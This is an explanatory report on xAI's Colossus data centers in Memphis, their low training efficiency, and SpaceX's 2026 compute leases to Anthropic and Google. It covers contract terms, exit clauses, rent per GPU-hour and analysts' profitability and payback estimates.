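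These comparisons are a bit harsh on xAI. Companies tend to publish results from training runs that went well, and ByteDance got its 55.2% on 12,288 GPUs. xAI's figure was an average over several weeks and, as far as anyone has reported, over its whole fleet of 500,000 to 550,000 chips. Such an average can include experiments, pauses between runs and chips doing something other than training. The Information notes that training is often "bursty", with researchers using many GPUs at once and then far fewer while they study the results.

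A chip can run a program all day and still have a low MFU, because it spends much of the time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. The 11% figure therefore doesn't mean that 89% of the chips were idle. Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, came close to that reading when he wrote that xAI could use only the equivalent of about 60,000 GPUs. The average would be 11% if every chip trained at 11%, but also if about a quarter trained at 40% and the rest did no training, and the memo's figure doesn't show which was closer to the truth. Since nobody reaches 100%, a fairer comparison is with a company at 40%, which could have done the same work with roughly 140,000 to 150,000 similar chips.

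Tom's Hardware attributes the 11% to the mixture of chips at Colossus 1. The numbers don't support this, for two reasons. The first is that mixing chips can't lower MFU that far. In the illustration above, a Blackwell chip slows at worst to the speed of a Hopper, which is 40% of its own. A fleet that would otherwise reach an MFU of 40% would then drop to 16%. At Colossus 1 alone, where most of the chips are Hoppers, MFU would drop only to about 35%.

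The other reason is that more than half of the chips were somewhere else. Suppose the fleet had 500,000 GPUs, and the 280,000 outside Colossus 1 were all Blackwell chips. Even if Colossus 1 had contributed no useful work at all, the other chips would have been running at an MFU of only about 15%:

0.11 × (250,000 + 700,000) ÷ 700,000 ≈ 0.15

The calculation is rough, but it casts doubt on Mirae's argument. If mixed chips were the main problem, the newer and more uniform Colossus 2 should have been doing well, and it apparently wasn't.

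According to Mujtaba, the main problem was immature software for dividing work among the chips and supplying them with data. That seems plausible for a company that had enlarged its fleet so fast. Reinforcement learning may also have contributed. In this kind of training, the model writes answers and learns from their scores, and writing them uses little of a chip's arithmetic speed. In 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues thought xAI's unusual approach to reinforcement learning might help it overtake its rivals. If xAI was using reinforcement learning heavily, some of the low MFU would reflect the type of work rather than bad engineering.

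Mujtaba reported that xAI's target was 50%, with no published deadline. Musk was still worried about efficiency in November, when he warned SpaceX engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offense, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Why the site still suited inference

Most of these difficulties matter much less in inference, because the servers don't have to wait for one another. In the illustration, the old site's 220,000 chips would deliver all 250,000 units per second without any special division of the work.

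Distance hardly matters either. A chatbot takes seconds to write a reply, and nobody will notice another 80 microseconds.

As ActuIA explains, arithmetic speed usually limits training, while memory speed usually limits inference. To produce each new token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, and they do relatively little arithmetic with each one. Inference can therefore run well at a low MFU, and xAI's 11% doesn't show how well Anthropic could run Claude on the same chips.

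An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, but it has more memory and reads it about 1.4 times as fast. In a training job that uses both, the H200s often have to wait for the H100s. In inference, an H200 can produce answers faster than an H100 and hold more of a model.

Memory size does make some servers more convenient than others. A 1-trillion-parameter model stored at 1 byte per parameter takes up 1,000 gigabytes. A typical server with eight H100s has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so the model needs two such servers. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, which is just enough. An operator with several models can put the largest on the newest machines and the smaller ones on the H100s. *Compute is revenue*, a June 2026 investor note from the Singaporean bank UOB, likewise argued that older chips remain useful for inference and for adapting existing models.

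SpaceX could have used Colossus 1 this way for Grok, but Grok had too few users to need all of it. Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Even its paying customers were hitting limits on how much they could use Claude, and Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic wanted the new capacity mainly to raise those limits.

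## The lease to Anthropic and its disputed length, May 2026

On May 6, 2026, Anthropic and SpaceX announced that Anthropic would use all the computing power at Colossus 1. They did not disclose the price or length of the lease. Two weeks later, SpaceX told investors that Anthropic had agreed to pay through May 2029, but eight days after that, Musk called the deal a 180-day lease. The contract would be worth about $45 billion if it ran through May 2029 and only a small fraction of that if it lasted 180 days.

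### Why Anthropic wanted the chips

Anthropic was short of computing power because its business had grown faster than it could add chips. Its annualized revenue had passed $30 billion, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. The company was limiting how much customers could use Claude and shifting toward charging them by use, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026).

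Anthropic loosened its usage limits on the day of the announcement. It doubled the five-hour allowance for Claude Code on most paid plans, stopped lowering the limits at busy times for individual subscribers, and let developers send many more requests to its Opus models. The chips at Colossus 1 were only due "within the month", so Anthropic must have already had some capacity available or expected the first chips very soon. It attributed the changes partly to its other recent computing deals.

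Those other deals were much larger but slower. Amazon had agreed to supply up to 5 gigawatts, including nearly 1 gigawatt by the end of 2026, and another 5 gigawatts from Google and Broadcom would start to arrive in 2027. Colossus 1 offered only 0.3 gigawatts, but it was already running. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use the SpaceX chips mainly for inference. Colossus 1 was best suited to that work.

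The site also had a bad environmental reputation because of its gas turbines, but Anthropic needed capacity badly enough to put up with the criticism. Willison quoted Andy Masley, a writer who usually defends data centers against environmental criticism, as saying he wouldn't run his computing there.

### Musk's change of mind

Earlier in 2026, Musk had called Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil". After the announcement, he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior people at Anthropic, asking how they made sure that Claude was good for humanity. He was impressed, and Morningstar quotes him as saying "no one set off my evil detector".

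It's hard to know how much those meetings mattered. SpaceX signed the agreements on May 3, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, an analysis by Cape Fear Advisors for an investment newsletter. That was the end of the week in which the meetings took place, and companies don't usually negotiate a contract this large in a few days, so Musk was probably deciding whether to approve a deal that was already well advanced.

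Musk had other reasons to approve the lease. SpaceX was about to sell shares and had a supercomputer it was struggling to use for Grok. Jones (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic’s tie up with Elon Musk paves way for space data centers* that the deal also helped OpenAI's biggest competitor while Musk was fighting OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in court.

Musk wrote publicly that SpaceX reserved the right to take back the computing power if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, which would make SpaceX an unusually risky supplier. SpaceX did not mention this right when it described the contract in its prospectus. But SpaceX hardly needs it, because either company can end the contract without giving a reason after an initial period.

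### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20. It disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the chips into service. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments. There are 35 months at the full rate, from July 2026 to May 2029:

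35 × $1.25 billion = $43.75 billion

The reduced fees for May and June come on top of that. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider.

The companies' May 6 announcement covered only Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 GPUs. The contract in the prospectus covers both Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and SpaceX put the total at approximately 325,000 GPUs in its June 1 amendment. The monthly fee pays for all of them, so dividing it by 220,000 overstates the rent per chip by almost half.

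Accounts differ on when the extra 105,000 chips were added to the deal. Bloomberg described the deal as expanded, and Verdict wrote that Anthropic added Colossus 2 after the original agreement. Cape Fear Advisors describes the May 3 agreements as covering all 325,000 chips from the start, which would mean the companies announced the smaller part first. Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 throughout June.

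SpaceX also changed how it described the chips. In May it told investors that the deal let it "monetize unused compute capacity". The June version referred instead to monetizing "a portion of the compute capacity", and SpaceX didn't explain the edit. The first wording fits Colossus 1 fairly well, but SpaceX was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2, and calling chips there unused would have raised questions about how much it needed them.

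### 180 days or three years?

SpaceX also told investors in the May 20 prospectus that either party could terminate the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage, which Willison highlighted, mentioned no minimum term.

Musk described the lease differently on May 28. In posts quoted by Jain (2026) in *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*, he wrote that SpaceX had not committed to a multi-year lease of Colossus, and called the deal "a 180 day lease with 90 day notice mutual cancellation thereafter". He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and might need the chips back if computing power became "super tight", though it would give Anthropic a reasonable way out.

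Four days later SpaceX amended the prospectus to let either side give 90 days' notice only "after the initial three-month period". Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* drew attention to this addition, which largely reconciles the two accounts. Three months plus 90 days is about 180 days, so Musk was probably counting the notice period as part of the lease. Taken literally, though, his word "thereafter" means that notice could start only after 180 days, so the lease would last at least 270 days.

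The table shows how much revenue the lease assured under each reading if the period began when the companies signed on May 3. It leaves out the reduced fees for May and June, which SpaceX didn't disclose.

| Reading of the contract | Earliest possible end | Fees assured at the full rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days' notice at any time (May 20 prospectus) | August 1, 2026 | about $1.25 billion |
| Three months, then 90 days' notice (June 1 amendment) | November 1, 2026 | about $5 billion |
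| 180 days, then 90 days' notice (Musk's post, taken literally) | January 28, 2027 | about $8.6 billion |
| Nobody gives notice | End of May 2029 | $43.75 billion |

If the 180 days ran from the announcement instead, they ended on November 2. The second row gives the most reliable reading, because a company is legally liable for what it puts in a prospectus and SpaceX kept the clause in the final version of June 12. On that reading, Anthropic had firmly committed to only about 11% of the full-rate fees. After the initial period, SpaceX could count on at most the next 90 days' rent, about $3.7 billion.

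The short term let SpaceX take the chips back for Grok, or rent them to someone else for more if prices rose. But Anthropic had the same right to leave, so SpaceX lacked the protection that neoclouds usually get from multi-year contracts.

The 90-day notice term also gave SpaceX a legal advantage. On May 29 the staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements publicly. A company has to file even an ordinary commercial contract if its business is "substantially dependent" on it. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that SpaceX argued in its June 1 reply that it didn't depend on Anthropic, partly because it could easily rent the chips to someone else and partly because either side could leave on 90 days' notice.

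SpaceX therefore benefited from both descriptions. The payments through 2029 made the AI business look valuable to investors, while the easy exit helped justify keeping the contract private. Musk's claim that SpaceX had requested the short term is hard to check. SpaceX supported it in a letter to the SEC, saying it had negotiated for the termination clause because of the flexibility, but that is only one side's account.

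### The contract grew instead of ending

The lease did not end in early November. By then the two companies had more than doubled it.

The first sign came in late September, when Reuters reported on documents from Anthropic's preparations to go public. They put the maximum value of the contract at $84.5 billion, still with 90 days' notice, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. Anthropic then published its own S-1 on October 26, a week before the 180 days were up. It disclosed that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX's AI unit between May and October. Cape Fear Advisors compared the new terms with the old ones:

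| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee at full delivery | $1.25 billion | about $3.1 billion |
| Total over the full term | $43.75–46.25 billion | up to $120.5 billion |
| When either side can first give notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest possible end | About November 1, 2026 | Early April and end of May 2027 |

Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all of the capacity by December. At June's rent per chip, $3.1 billion a month would pay for about 800,000 GPUs. Neither company has published the real number, which may be quite different because newer chips usually cost more to rent.

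The end date may also have moved. Anthropic says only that the terms extend "into 2029". Cape Fear Advisors calculated that if the terms still ended in May 2029, between $5.8 billion and $18.75 billion of the $120.5 billion maximum would go unspent. Either the contract now ends later in 2029, or the maximum includes capacity that Anthropic may never take.

SpaceX's accounts also suggest that the contract was growing, though the company avoided naming Anthropic in its filings after the June prospectus. It reported that "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its $14.6 billion third-quarter revenue. That is about $5.03 billion, or $1.68 billion a month, a third more than the June contract required. Bloomberg reported on October 29 that Customer B was Anthropic.

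We can use the same accounts to estimate the reduced fees for May and June. Customer B supplied 19.5% of revenue in the second quarter and 24.2% over the first nine months of the year. Revenue in the first quarter was $4.7 billion. If Customer B paid nothing that quarter, these percentages fit together only if second-quarter revenue was about $7.8 billion:

0.195 × $7.8 billion ≈ $1.5 billion

SpaceX had therefore earned roughly $6.5 billion from Anthropic by the end of September, about as much as the June terms had guaranteed through November 1, counting the reduced fees.

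The new terms are longer, but they don't assure SpaceX of a much larger share of the total. If all the chips are in service from the start of December, Anthropic owes the full $3.1 billion for each of the four months through March. One agreement can end in early April and the other at the end of May. Anthropic doesn't disclose how the fee divides between them, so the assured amount from December onward is between $12.4 billion and $18.6 billion, or 10% to 15% of the $120.5 billion maximum.

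### Will Anthropic stay?

Anthropic has a reason to end the lease when it can. In an amendment to its S-1 on November 2, it disclosed that it had bought $5.0 billion of computing power under short-term commitments in the third quarter. That computing power cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts, and was one of the two main causes of a $567 million operating loss that quarter. Anthropic didn't name the supplier, but the amount is almost exactly what Customer B paid SpaceX in the same quarter.

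Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. It is also preparing to set up its own data centers, Forlini (2026) reported for Fortune in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) concluded in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic would drop SpaceX first, because it was the most expensive supplier Anthropic named and the only one whose contract either side could end on 90 days' notice.

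That seems a reasonable guess about what Anthropic wants, but it may not have the replacements in time. About $213.8 billion of its future commitments either carry termination rights or depend on conditions such as a supplier getting financing, buildings or permits. Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027, months after it could first leave SpaceX. If those projects run late, or demand for Claude keeps growing as it did in 2026, Anthropic may have to keep paying the higher price.

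In November Musk responded to a report that Anthropic might stop renting after the middle of 2027. He wrote on X that SpaceX would gladly take the computing power back, but that he expected the opposite to happen, according to *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He had also talked in May about taking the chips back, and SpaceX then agreed to rent Anthropic far more computing power.

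## Cathie Wood's forecast and the doubts about it, May and June 2026

Cathie Wood, the founder and chief executive of the US investment firm ARK Invest, predicted that the lease would take SpaceX "from massive losses at Colossus to significant profitability as a neocloud", with annual revenue that she estimated at $5–6 billion or more. Krietzberg quoted her forecast on May 14, six days before SpaceX published the rent, which was higher than Wood had expected. High rent doesn't guarantee a profit, however, and some analysts doubted that renting out chips was a good business.

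### What Wood predicted and what her firm owned

Wood didn't define "significant profitability", and the lease's effect on profit depends on the measure used. SpaceX's AI segment reported an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026, before the lease, or about $9.9 billion a year at that rate. On adjusted EBITDA, which leaves out depreciation, interest, tax and a few other items, the segment lost $609 million, or about $2.4 billion a year. Another $5–6 billion of annual revenue would have more than covered the smaller loss. It would have covered only half to three-fifths of the larger one, even if serving Anthropic had cost nothing.

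Her wording suggests she was thinking of Colossus alone. In that case the cost of developing Grok doesn't matter, and SpaceX makes a profit if the rent exceeds the cost of owning and running the leased chips.

Wood's firm, ARK, had invested in both sides of the deal. When ARK's venture fund first bought shares in xAI in 2024, they made up about 2% of its holdings and Anthropic about 5.5%, according to Mehra's *Cathie Wood's Ark invests in Elon Musk’s xAI*. The fund also owned part of SpaceX. These positions were small, since the whole fund was worth $60 million. ARK still held shares in both xAI and Anthropic when Wood discussed them on the Limitless Podcast, after xAI had bought X. SpaceX then bought xAI, which combined two of ARK's investments in one company, and ARK later put $80 million into SpaceX shares, according to Fox Business' *Cathie Wood says battered SpaceX could become 'most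 important company'*.

ARK's reasons for liking xAI had changed since 2024, when its chief futurist, Brett Winton, praised xAI's access to X's audience and data and Musk's focus on speed. In 2026 Wood based her case on xAI's chips, which would run another company's model.

### How Mirae reached the same number

Mirae Asset Securities, which had blamed xAI's training problems on its mixture of chips, also estimated annual revenue of $5–6 billion. It calculated this from an estimated hourly rent for each kind of chip, according to Tom's Hardware. Mirae's report was dated May 8, so Wood may have relied on it or on a similar calculation.

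The table below applies the same method to Mirae's chip counts. The H100 rent is SemiAnalysis's market average for March 2026, cited in Harmon (2026), *Anthropic Will Pay $40 Billion to Rent 220,000 GPUs From a Rival*. The other two rents are illustrative.

| Chip | Number | Rent per GPU-hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 150,000 | $2.35 | $3.1 billion |
| H200 | 50,000 | $2.80 | $1.2 billion |
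| GB200 | 20,000 | $4.50 | $0.8 billion |
| All | 220,000 | $2.65 on average | $5.1 billion |

YK Research's *SpaceX–Anthropic Colossus 1 Lease* (2026) gets almost the same total from a single average rent:

220,000 × $2.60 × 8,760 ≈ $5.0 billion

The top of Mirae's range, $6 billion, requires a rent of about $3.11. At the 2025 neocloud median of $3.33, Colossus 1 would bring in $6.4 billion. Wood's revenue forecast therefore assumed that Anthropic would pay roughly what other customers were paying for similar chips.

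These calculations also assume that every chip earns rent every hour of the year. That would be too optimistic for most neoclouds, but it is more reasonable here because Anthropic took the whole site for a fixed monthly fee. ActuIA describes the fee as a capacity reservation, not an hourly rate, so Anthropic owes the same amount even if a chip sits idle. YK Research worried more about a low price, high running costs, and whether the site's network and reliability problems would limit inference too.

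Other estimates from before May 20 were lower. New Street Research expected revenue of $3–4 billion a year and more than $2.5 billion in cash profit, according to chamath's *SpaceX and Anthropic 300MW Compute Partnership*. *Forget Grok. Musk's AI Edge Is Infrastructure, Not Software*, a Bloomberg Opinion column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, cited estimates of $3–5 billion.

Mirae also compared its revenue figure of $5–6 billion with xAI's net loss, which it put at about $6 billion a year. Tom's Hardware concluded that one contract could bring xAI close to breaking even. Although revenue isn't profit, the comparison is fairly reasonable here because xAI's loss already included the costs of owning or leasing the chips and running the site. Renting out the same machines added a lot of revenue and little new cost.

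Mirae's $6 billion net loss figure is the weaker part of the comparison. The AI segment's operating loss was $6.4 billion in 2025 and had reached an annual rate of $9.9 billion by early 2026. These figures aren't directly comparable with Mirae's, because they include X and measure operating rather than net loss. But the segment's losses were growing quickly, and a fixed rent from Colossus 1 would cover a smaller share of them as they grew.

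### Why $7.78 an hour was the wrong price

When the price came out on May 20, at $15 billion a year, it was about three times what most analysts had expected. The passage that Willison quoted from the prospectus that day didn't say how many chips the money paid for. The only number in circulation was the 220,000 at Colossus 1, which gives:

$15 billion ÷ (220,000 × 8,760) ≈ $7.78 per GPU-hour

Harmon published this figure on May 27. He concluded that Anthropic was paying about twice Amazon's on-demand price for an H100, $3.92, and more than three times the market average. He did warn that the number of chips might be wrong. The count of 325,000 that SpaceX gave five days later brings the price down by a third:

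$15 billion ÷ (325,000 × 8,760) ≈ $5.27 per GPU-hour

Even then the old count didn't disappear. Constellation Research still gave it as a little over 222,000 when SpaceX announced its next big customer.

At $5.27, Anthropic was paying about twice the rent in YK Research's calculation. Much of the difference comes from better chips. The extra 105,000 GPUs were at Colossus 2, which xAI had built around Blackwell. Harmon reckons that a GB200 trains language models about 2.5 times as fast as an H100. Suppose all the extra chips are Blackwell, and count each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s and each H200 as one:

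200,000 + (125,000 × 2.5) = 512,500 H100 equivalents

The rent then comes to $3.34 per H100-equivalent hour, which is almost exactly the median neocloud rent for 2025 and about 40% above the average for March 2026. Anthropic was paying a premium, but a far smaller one than it would have been at $7.78.

By the same weighting, Colossus 1 accounts for 250,000 of the H100 equivalents, or 49%, so its share of the rent is about $7.3 billion a year. Dividing the rent equally among the chips would make its share $10.2 billion. Wood's revenue forecast of $5–6 billion was too low either way, although her "or more" allowed for a higher figure.

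Anthropic could afford the premium if the chips brought in enough new business. Mirae had estimated that every dollar Anthropic spent on computing for inference would produce three dollars of revenue, a ratio it took from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. If that ratio held for the whole contract, $15 billion of rent would produce $45 billion of revenue.

### Half the investment back in a year

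In June, Wood made a stronger argument on ARK's video program. She said SpaceX had built Colossus 1 and 2 for roughly $30 billion and that Anthropic was paying $15 billion a year, so one year's rent would return half of the investment. She called this "mind-blowing", according to the transcript in CEOInterviews' *Cathie Wood on AI infrastructure*. She said she might not have the $30 billion exactly right.

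The number is plausible as a measure of what SpaceX had spent. According to the company's accounts, capital expenditure in the AI segment was $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, or $20.4 billion in 15 months. That total excludes what xAI spent on Colossus 1 in 2024.

But Wood's own analysts had used a much higher cost. In ARK Invest's May 13 podcast, *SpaceX And Anthropic Partnership* (2026), they estimated that a 1-gigawatt data center costs about $60 billion, including $30 billion for GPUs, $19 billion for the building with its power and cooling, and about $10 billion for other computing equipment. Colossus 1 and 2 together had about 1 gigawatt, so by this estimate they should have cost twice what Wood said.

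But Anthropic was renting only part of the system. Colossus 1 has 0.3 gigawatts of capacity. If each of the 105,000 chips at Colossus 2 needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, they add another 0.2 gigawatts. That makes about half a gigawatt, which would cost $30 billion to build at ARK's prices. Wood's number is a reasonable estimate for the leased half, though she applied it to the whole system.

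The podcast also gave a payback time of about four years for a pure neocloud. ARK's analysts assumed that a gigawatt earns $15 billion a year in rent, so its $60 billion cost would take four years to recover. A company that runs its own successful model on the chips could earn $30 billion per gigawatt and recover the cost in two years. Wood's two years and her analysts' four don't really conflict, because Anthropic had agreed to pay $15 billion for half a gigawatt, double the rent that ARK had assumed a week before the price came out.

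All these payback times divide cost by revenue and ignore expenses, some of which are small. At 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, half a gigawatt of electricity costs about $0.3 billion a year, and 500 employees at $400,000 each would add $0.2 billion. New Street's estimate implies that running Colossus 1 would cost less than $1.5 billion a year. Allowing $2 billion a year for all the leased chips therefore seems fairly generous, and it lengthens Wood's payback only from 2 years to 2.3.

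Depreciation matters much more. To test both of her claims, the next table spreads the cost of the sites over five years. At ARK's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt, that cost comes to $18 billion for Colossus 1 and $30 billion for everything Anthropic rents.

| Billions of dollars a year | Colossus 1 at Wood's forecast | All leased chips at the disclosed price |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | 5.5 | 15.0 |
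| Running costs | −1.4 | −2.0 |
| Depreciation | −3.6 | −6.0 |
| Operating income | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Interest at 8% on the full cost | −1.4 | −2.4 |
| Left before tax | −0.9 | 4.6 |

With the revenue Wood predicted in May, Colossus 1 would barely have made an operating profit, and it would have lost money if SpaceX had borrowed its full cost. The $18 billion is probably too high for a reused factory full of older chips. At $12 billion, operating income would be a modest $1.7 billion. The actual price gives a far better result, with $3 billion of operating income a year even if SpaceX wrote off the $30 billion over three years.

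All of this assumes that Anthropic stays. By the end of its first firm commitment, Anthropic would have paid only about $5 billion at the full rate, a sixth of the investment. Harmon considered the 90-day exit period the most important number in the contract, because he expected new supply to drive rents down. If Anthropic left after a year and SpaceX found another tenant at half the price, SpaceX would keep $13 billion after running costs in the first year and $5.5 billion a year after that. It would need about 4.1 years in total to recover $30 billion, almost the same as ARK's estimate for a pure neocloud. If the chips also sat idle for six months between tenants, payback would take nearly five years, and by then the oldest H100s would be more than six years old.

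ARK's own figures suggest a reason to worry about this. ARK estimated that OpenAI earns about $30 billion a year per gigawatt of inference. At that rate, Anthropic's half gigawatt would bring in $15 billion a year, all of which would go to rent. Mirae's estimate of three dollars in sales for every dollar spent is much more favorable. If ARK was closer to the truth, Anthropic was paying a high price because it urgently needed computing power, and would look for a cheaper source as soon as it could.

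In May, Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* made a much stronger claim, that SpaceX could recover its AI infrastructure spending in under a month. It relied on an earlier draft of the prospectus, which put the cost of the first Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. That figure can't include the chips, because ARK estimates that GPUs alone cost $30 million per megawatt, eleven times as much. SpaceX describes its low cost per megawatt as a cost of data center construction, so at best the rent could pay for the building and its power and cooling in about a month.

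### What other neoclouds earn

CoreWeave is a useful check on Wood's forecast because its 2025 revenue was $5.13 billion, almost the amount she expected from Colossus. It grew 168% that year but still had a net loss of $1.17 billion, according to LatestLY. Wood's firm, ARK, bought more than $49 million of CoreWeave shares in February 2026 and nearly $6 million more around the end of March, so she evidently considered losses at this stage acceptable.

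CoreWeave's main problem is the cost of its debt. In one quarter of 2026, it paid $640 million in interest and had an operating loss of $49 million, according to sanj2f3, in *Coreweave (and Nebius NV)*. It had increased its property and equipment from $4 billion to $63 billion in three years, mostly with borrowed money and leases. Rapid expansion makes its accounts look worse than those of a neocloud that has stopped growing, because CoreWeave has to pay for new chips before they earn a full year's rent.

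SpaceX expected to raise about $74 billion from its share sale, so it didn't have to borrow as heavily as CoreWeave. But it depended even more on one tenant. Anthropic was renting every chip at Colossus 1, while CoreWeave's two largest customers supplied 40% and 23% of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

Noah Weisberger, chief strategist at BCA Research, later argued that neoclouds might "destroy capital" by borrowing to expand what would become a low-margin commodity service. Dow Jones' *Neocloud Stocks Like CoreWeave Are Having a Moment* reported in August that his team had looked at six neoclouds and expected their spending to earn much lower returns than similar spending by the largest cloud companies. The H100s in Memphis are the same as those available elsewhere, so once chips are plentiful, a company renting them out has little to compete on except price. Wood's forecast depended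 on the shortage lasting at least until rental income had covered the cost of the chips.

The same concern affects what the business is worth to shareholders. Investors had valued Anthropic at roughly $380 billion when its revenue was about $14 billion a year, according to IDC (2026). That is 27 times revenue, which makes sense only if they expect rapid growth and high margins. Rent from aging chips offers slower growth and lower margins. At $135 a share, SpaceX was asking investors to value it at about $1.77 trillion. Even at Anthropic's multiple, Wood's $6 billion would account for only 9% of that, and the full $15 billion for 23%.

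Ben Thompson, author of the technology newsletter Stratechery, wrote in a May 27 article listed in *xAI* that no financial model justified the share sale, though he thought the prospect of data centers in space might be enough for investors.

### Surrender or a better business?

Thompson nevertheless liked the lease. In *SpaceX and Anthropic, xAI's Two Companies, Elon Musk and SpaceXAI's Future* (2026), he called it "shocking but not surprising" and said Musk should do more work for other companies. The Bloomberg Opinion column in Advisor Perspectives quoted his view that xAI was poorly suited, temperamentally and economically, to competing on models.

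The column argued that Musk is better at building physical systems than software. It cited Starlink's satellites and Tesla's 75,000 charging stations as successes, and X's lost advertisers and Tesla's disappointing self-driving technology as failures. Nearly half of the US data centers planned for 2026 faced delays or cancellation, so someone who could build them quickly had something valuable to sell. This is a good argument, and the speed of construction in Memphis supports it. The evidence that Colossus 1 had been sitting idle is much weaker, because the column treated xAI's 11% MFU as the share of computing power that Grok was using.

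Krietzberg thought the lease looked more like a pivot than xAI "waving the white flag" in the race to build the best models. Tejas Dessai of the investment firm Global X told him that SpaceX was "doubling down on what is working". Dessai thought the race to develop models might already be over and that infrastructure still offered plenty of opportunity. David Bader, a computing professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, expected such deals to become normal because AI companies don't yet earn enough to support the models they have. He compared AI companies to streaming services that gave up their closed systems and became suppliers or platforms.

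Constellation Research made a less flattering comparison with the same industry, likening SpaceX to a media company that licenses its shows to Netflix because it can't make a return on them itself. It wrote that SpaceX similarly couldn't make a return on Grok.

If ARK's numbers are right and a leading model earns $30 billion per gigawatt and a neocloud $15 billion, a lab should rent out its chips when its own model would earn less than half as much from them as the leaders do. SpaceX was far below that level. Its AI segment, which includes X's advertising, had revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, or $3.3 billion a year, from about 1 gigawatt of computing power. Anthropic was offering more than four times that annual revenue for half the capacity.

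That comparison is a little unfair to Grok, because SpaceX was using many of its chips for training, which earns nothing until the next model comes out. Renting out training chips brings in money now but may lead to a worse model later. IDC considered computing power one of the main things AI labs now competed on, which suggests that SpaceX was renting a rival something Grok might need. ARK's analysts accepted that SpaceX had given up the option to use 220,000 GPUs but thought it could replace them faster than its competitors could.

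## The search for more customers, May to December 2026

Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice, so SpaceX needed other customers to make renting a lasting business. On May 20, the day SpaceX published its prospectus, Musk wrote on X that the company was "offering AI compute as a service at significant scale" and was discussing similar deals with other companies. Trade press reports such as *Musk* (2026) covered this about six days later. Cursor was already due to use some of the chips, but it hardly counted as an outside customer because SpaceX was planning to buy it.

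By mid-September SpaceX had signed three more contracts, with Google, the startup Reflection AI, and a customer it didn't name. Anthropic still accounts for well over half of the rent that SpaceX is due from December, because its contract grew so much in the meantime.

### Data centers in orbit

In the same post, Musk predicted that SpaceX would eventually serve AI at a far larger scale, especially from data centers in orbit. The attraction is power, because a satellite in a suitable orbit gets sunlight almost all the time and needs no grid connection or gas turbines. But it has to radiate all its heat into space, since there is no air or water to carry the heat away, and technicians can't easily reach it to replace broken chips.

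The satellites would also need very large solar panels. Sunlight near Earth delivers about 1.36 kilowatts per square meter, and a good panel might convert 30% of that to electricity. Matching the 300 megawatts at Colossus 1 would take roughly 735,000 square meters of panels, or about 100 soccer fields.

Jones reported in May that Anthropic had said it wanted to work with SpaceX on orbital data centers, and Jain wrote that the two companies had discussed multiple gigawatts. SpaceX is currently renting out chips on the ground, and its earliest date for the satellites is 2028. The plan depends on Starship, the large reusable rocket SpaceX is still developing. In its second-quarter results, SpaceX (2026) reported two successful test flights of Starship's third version within 90 days. In July, Fortune (2026) described orbital data centers as likely years away.

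### Google's "bridge capacity"

SpaceX disclosed the Google deal on June 5, a week before its shares were due to start trading. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026 to June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and the associated processors and memory. Google would pay a reduced fee through September while SpaceX brought the chips into service, according to Reuters' *SpaceX lands Google AI compute deal after Anthropic pact ahead of IPO* (2026). The full fee totals $30.4 billion over 33 months, which Bloomberg's *SpaceX Inks $30 Billion Computing Power Deal With Google* (2026) rounds to $30 billion.

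Google was a surprising customer because it designs its own AI chips and, with Broadcom, had agreed to supply Anthropic with far more computing power than it was now renting from SpaceX. Google said it needed "bridge capacity" because demand for Gemini Enterprise, its platform for AI agents, had been higher than expected. In the same statement, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*, Google also calls the agreement short-term, which is odd for a contract that runs for almost three years but fits the exit terms.

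Either company can give 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, so the contract could end around the start of April 2027. By then Google would have paid the full fee for six months:

6 × $0.92 billion ≈ $5.5 billion

That is 18% of the full-rate total, a somewhat larger share than Anthropic had committed to in June, but SpaceX still can't count on most of the money.

Google was also an early investor in SpaceX, and one of its executives, Donald Harrison, sits on SpaceX's board. Google's price per chip was still much higher than Anthropic's, so there is no sign that these ties got it a discount.

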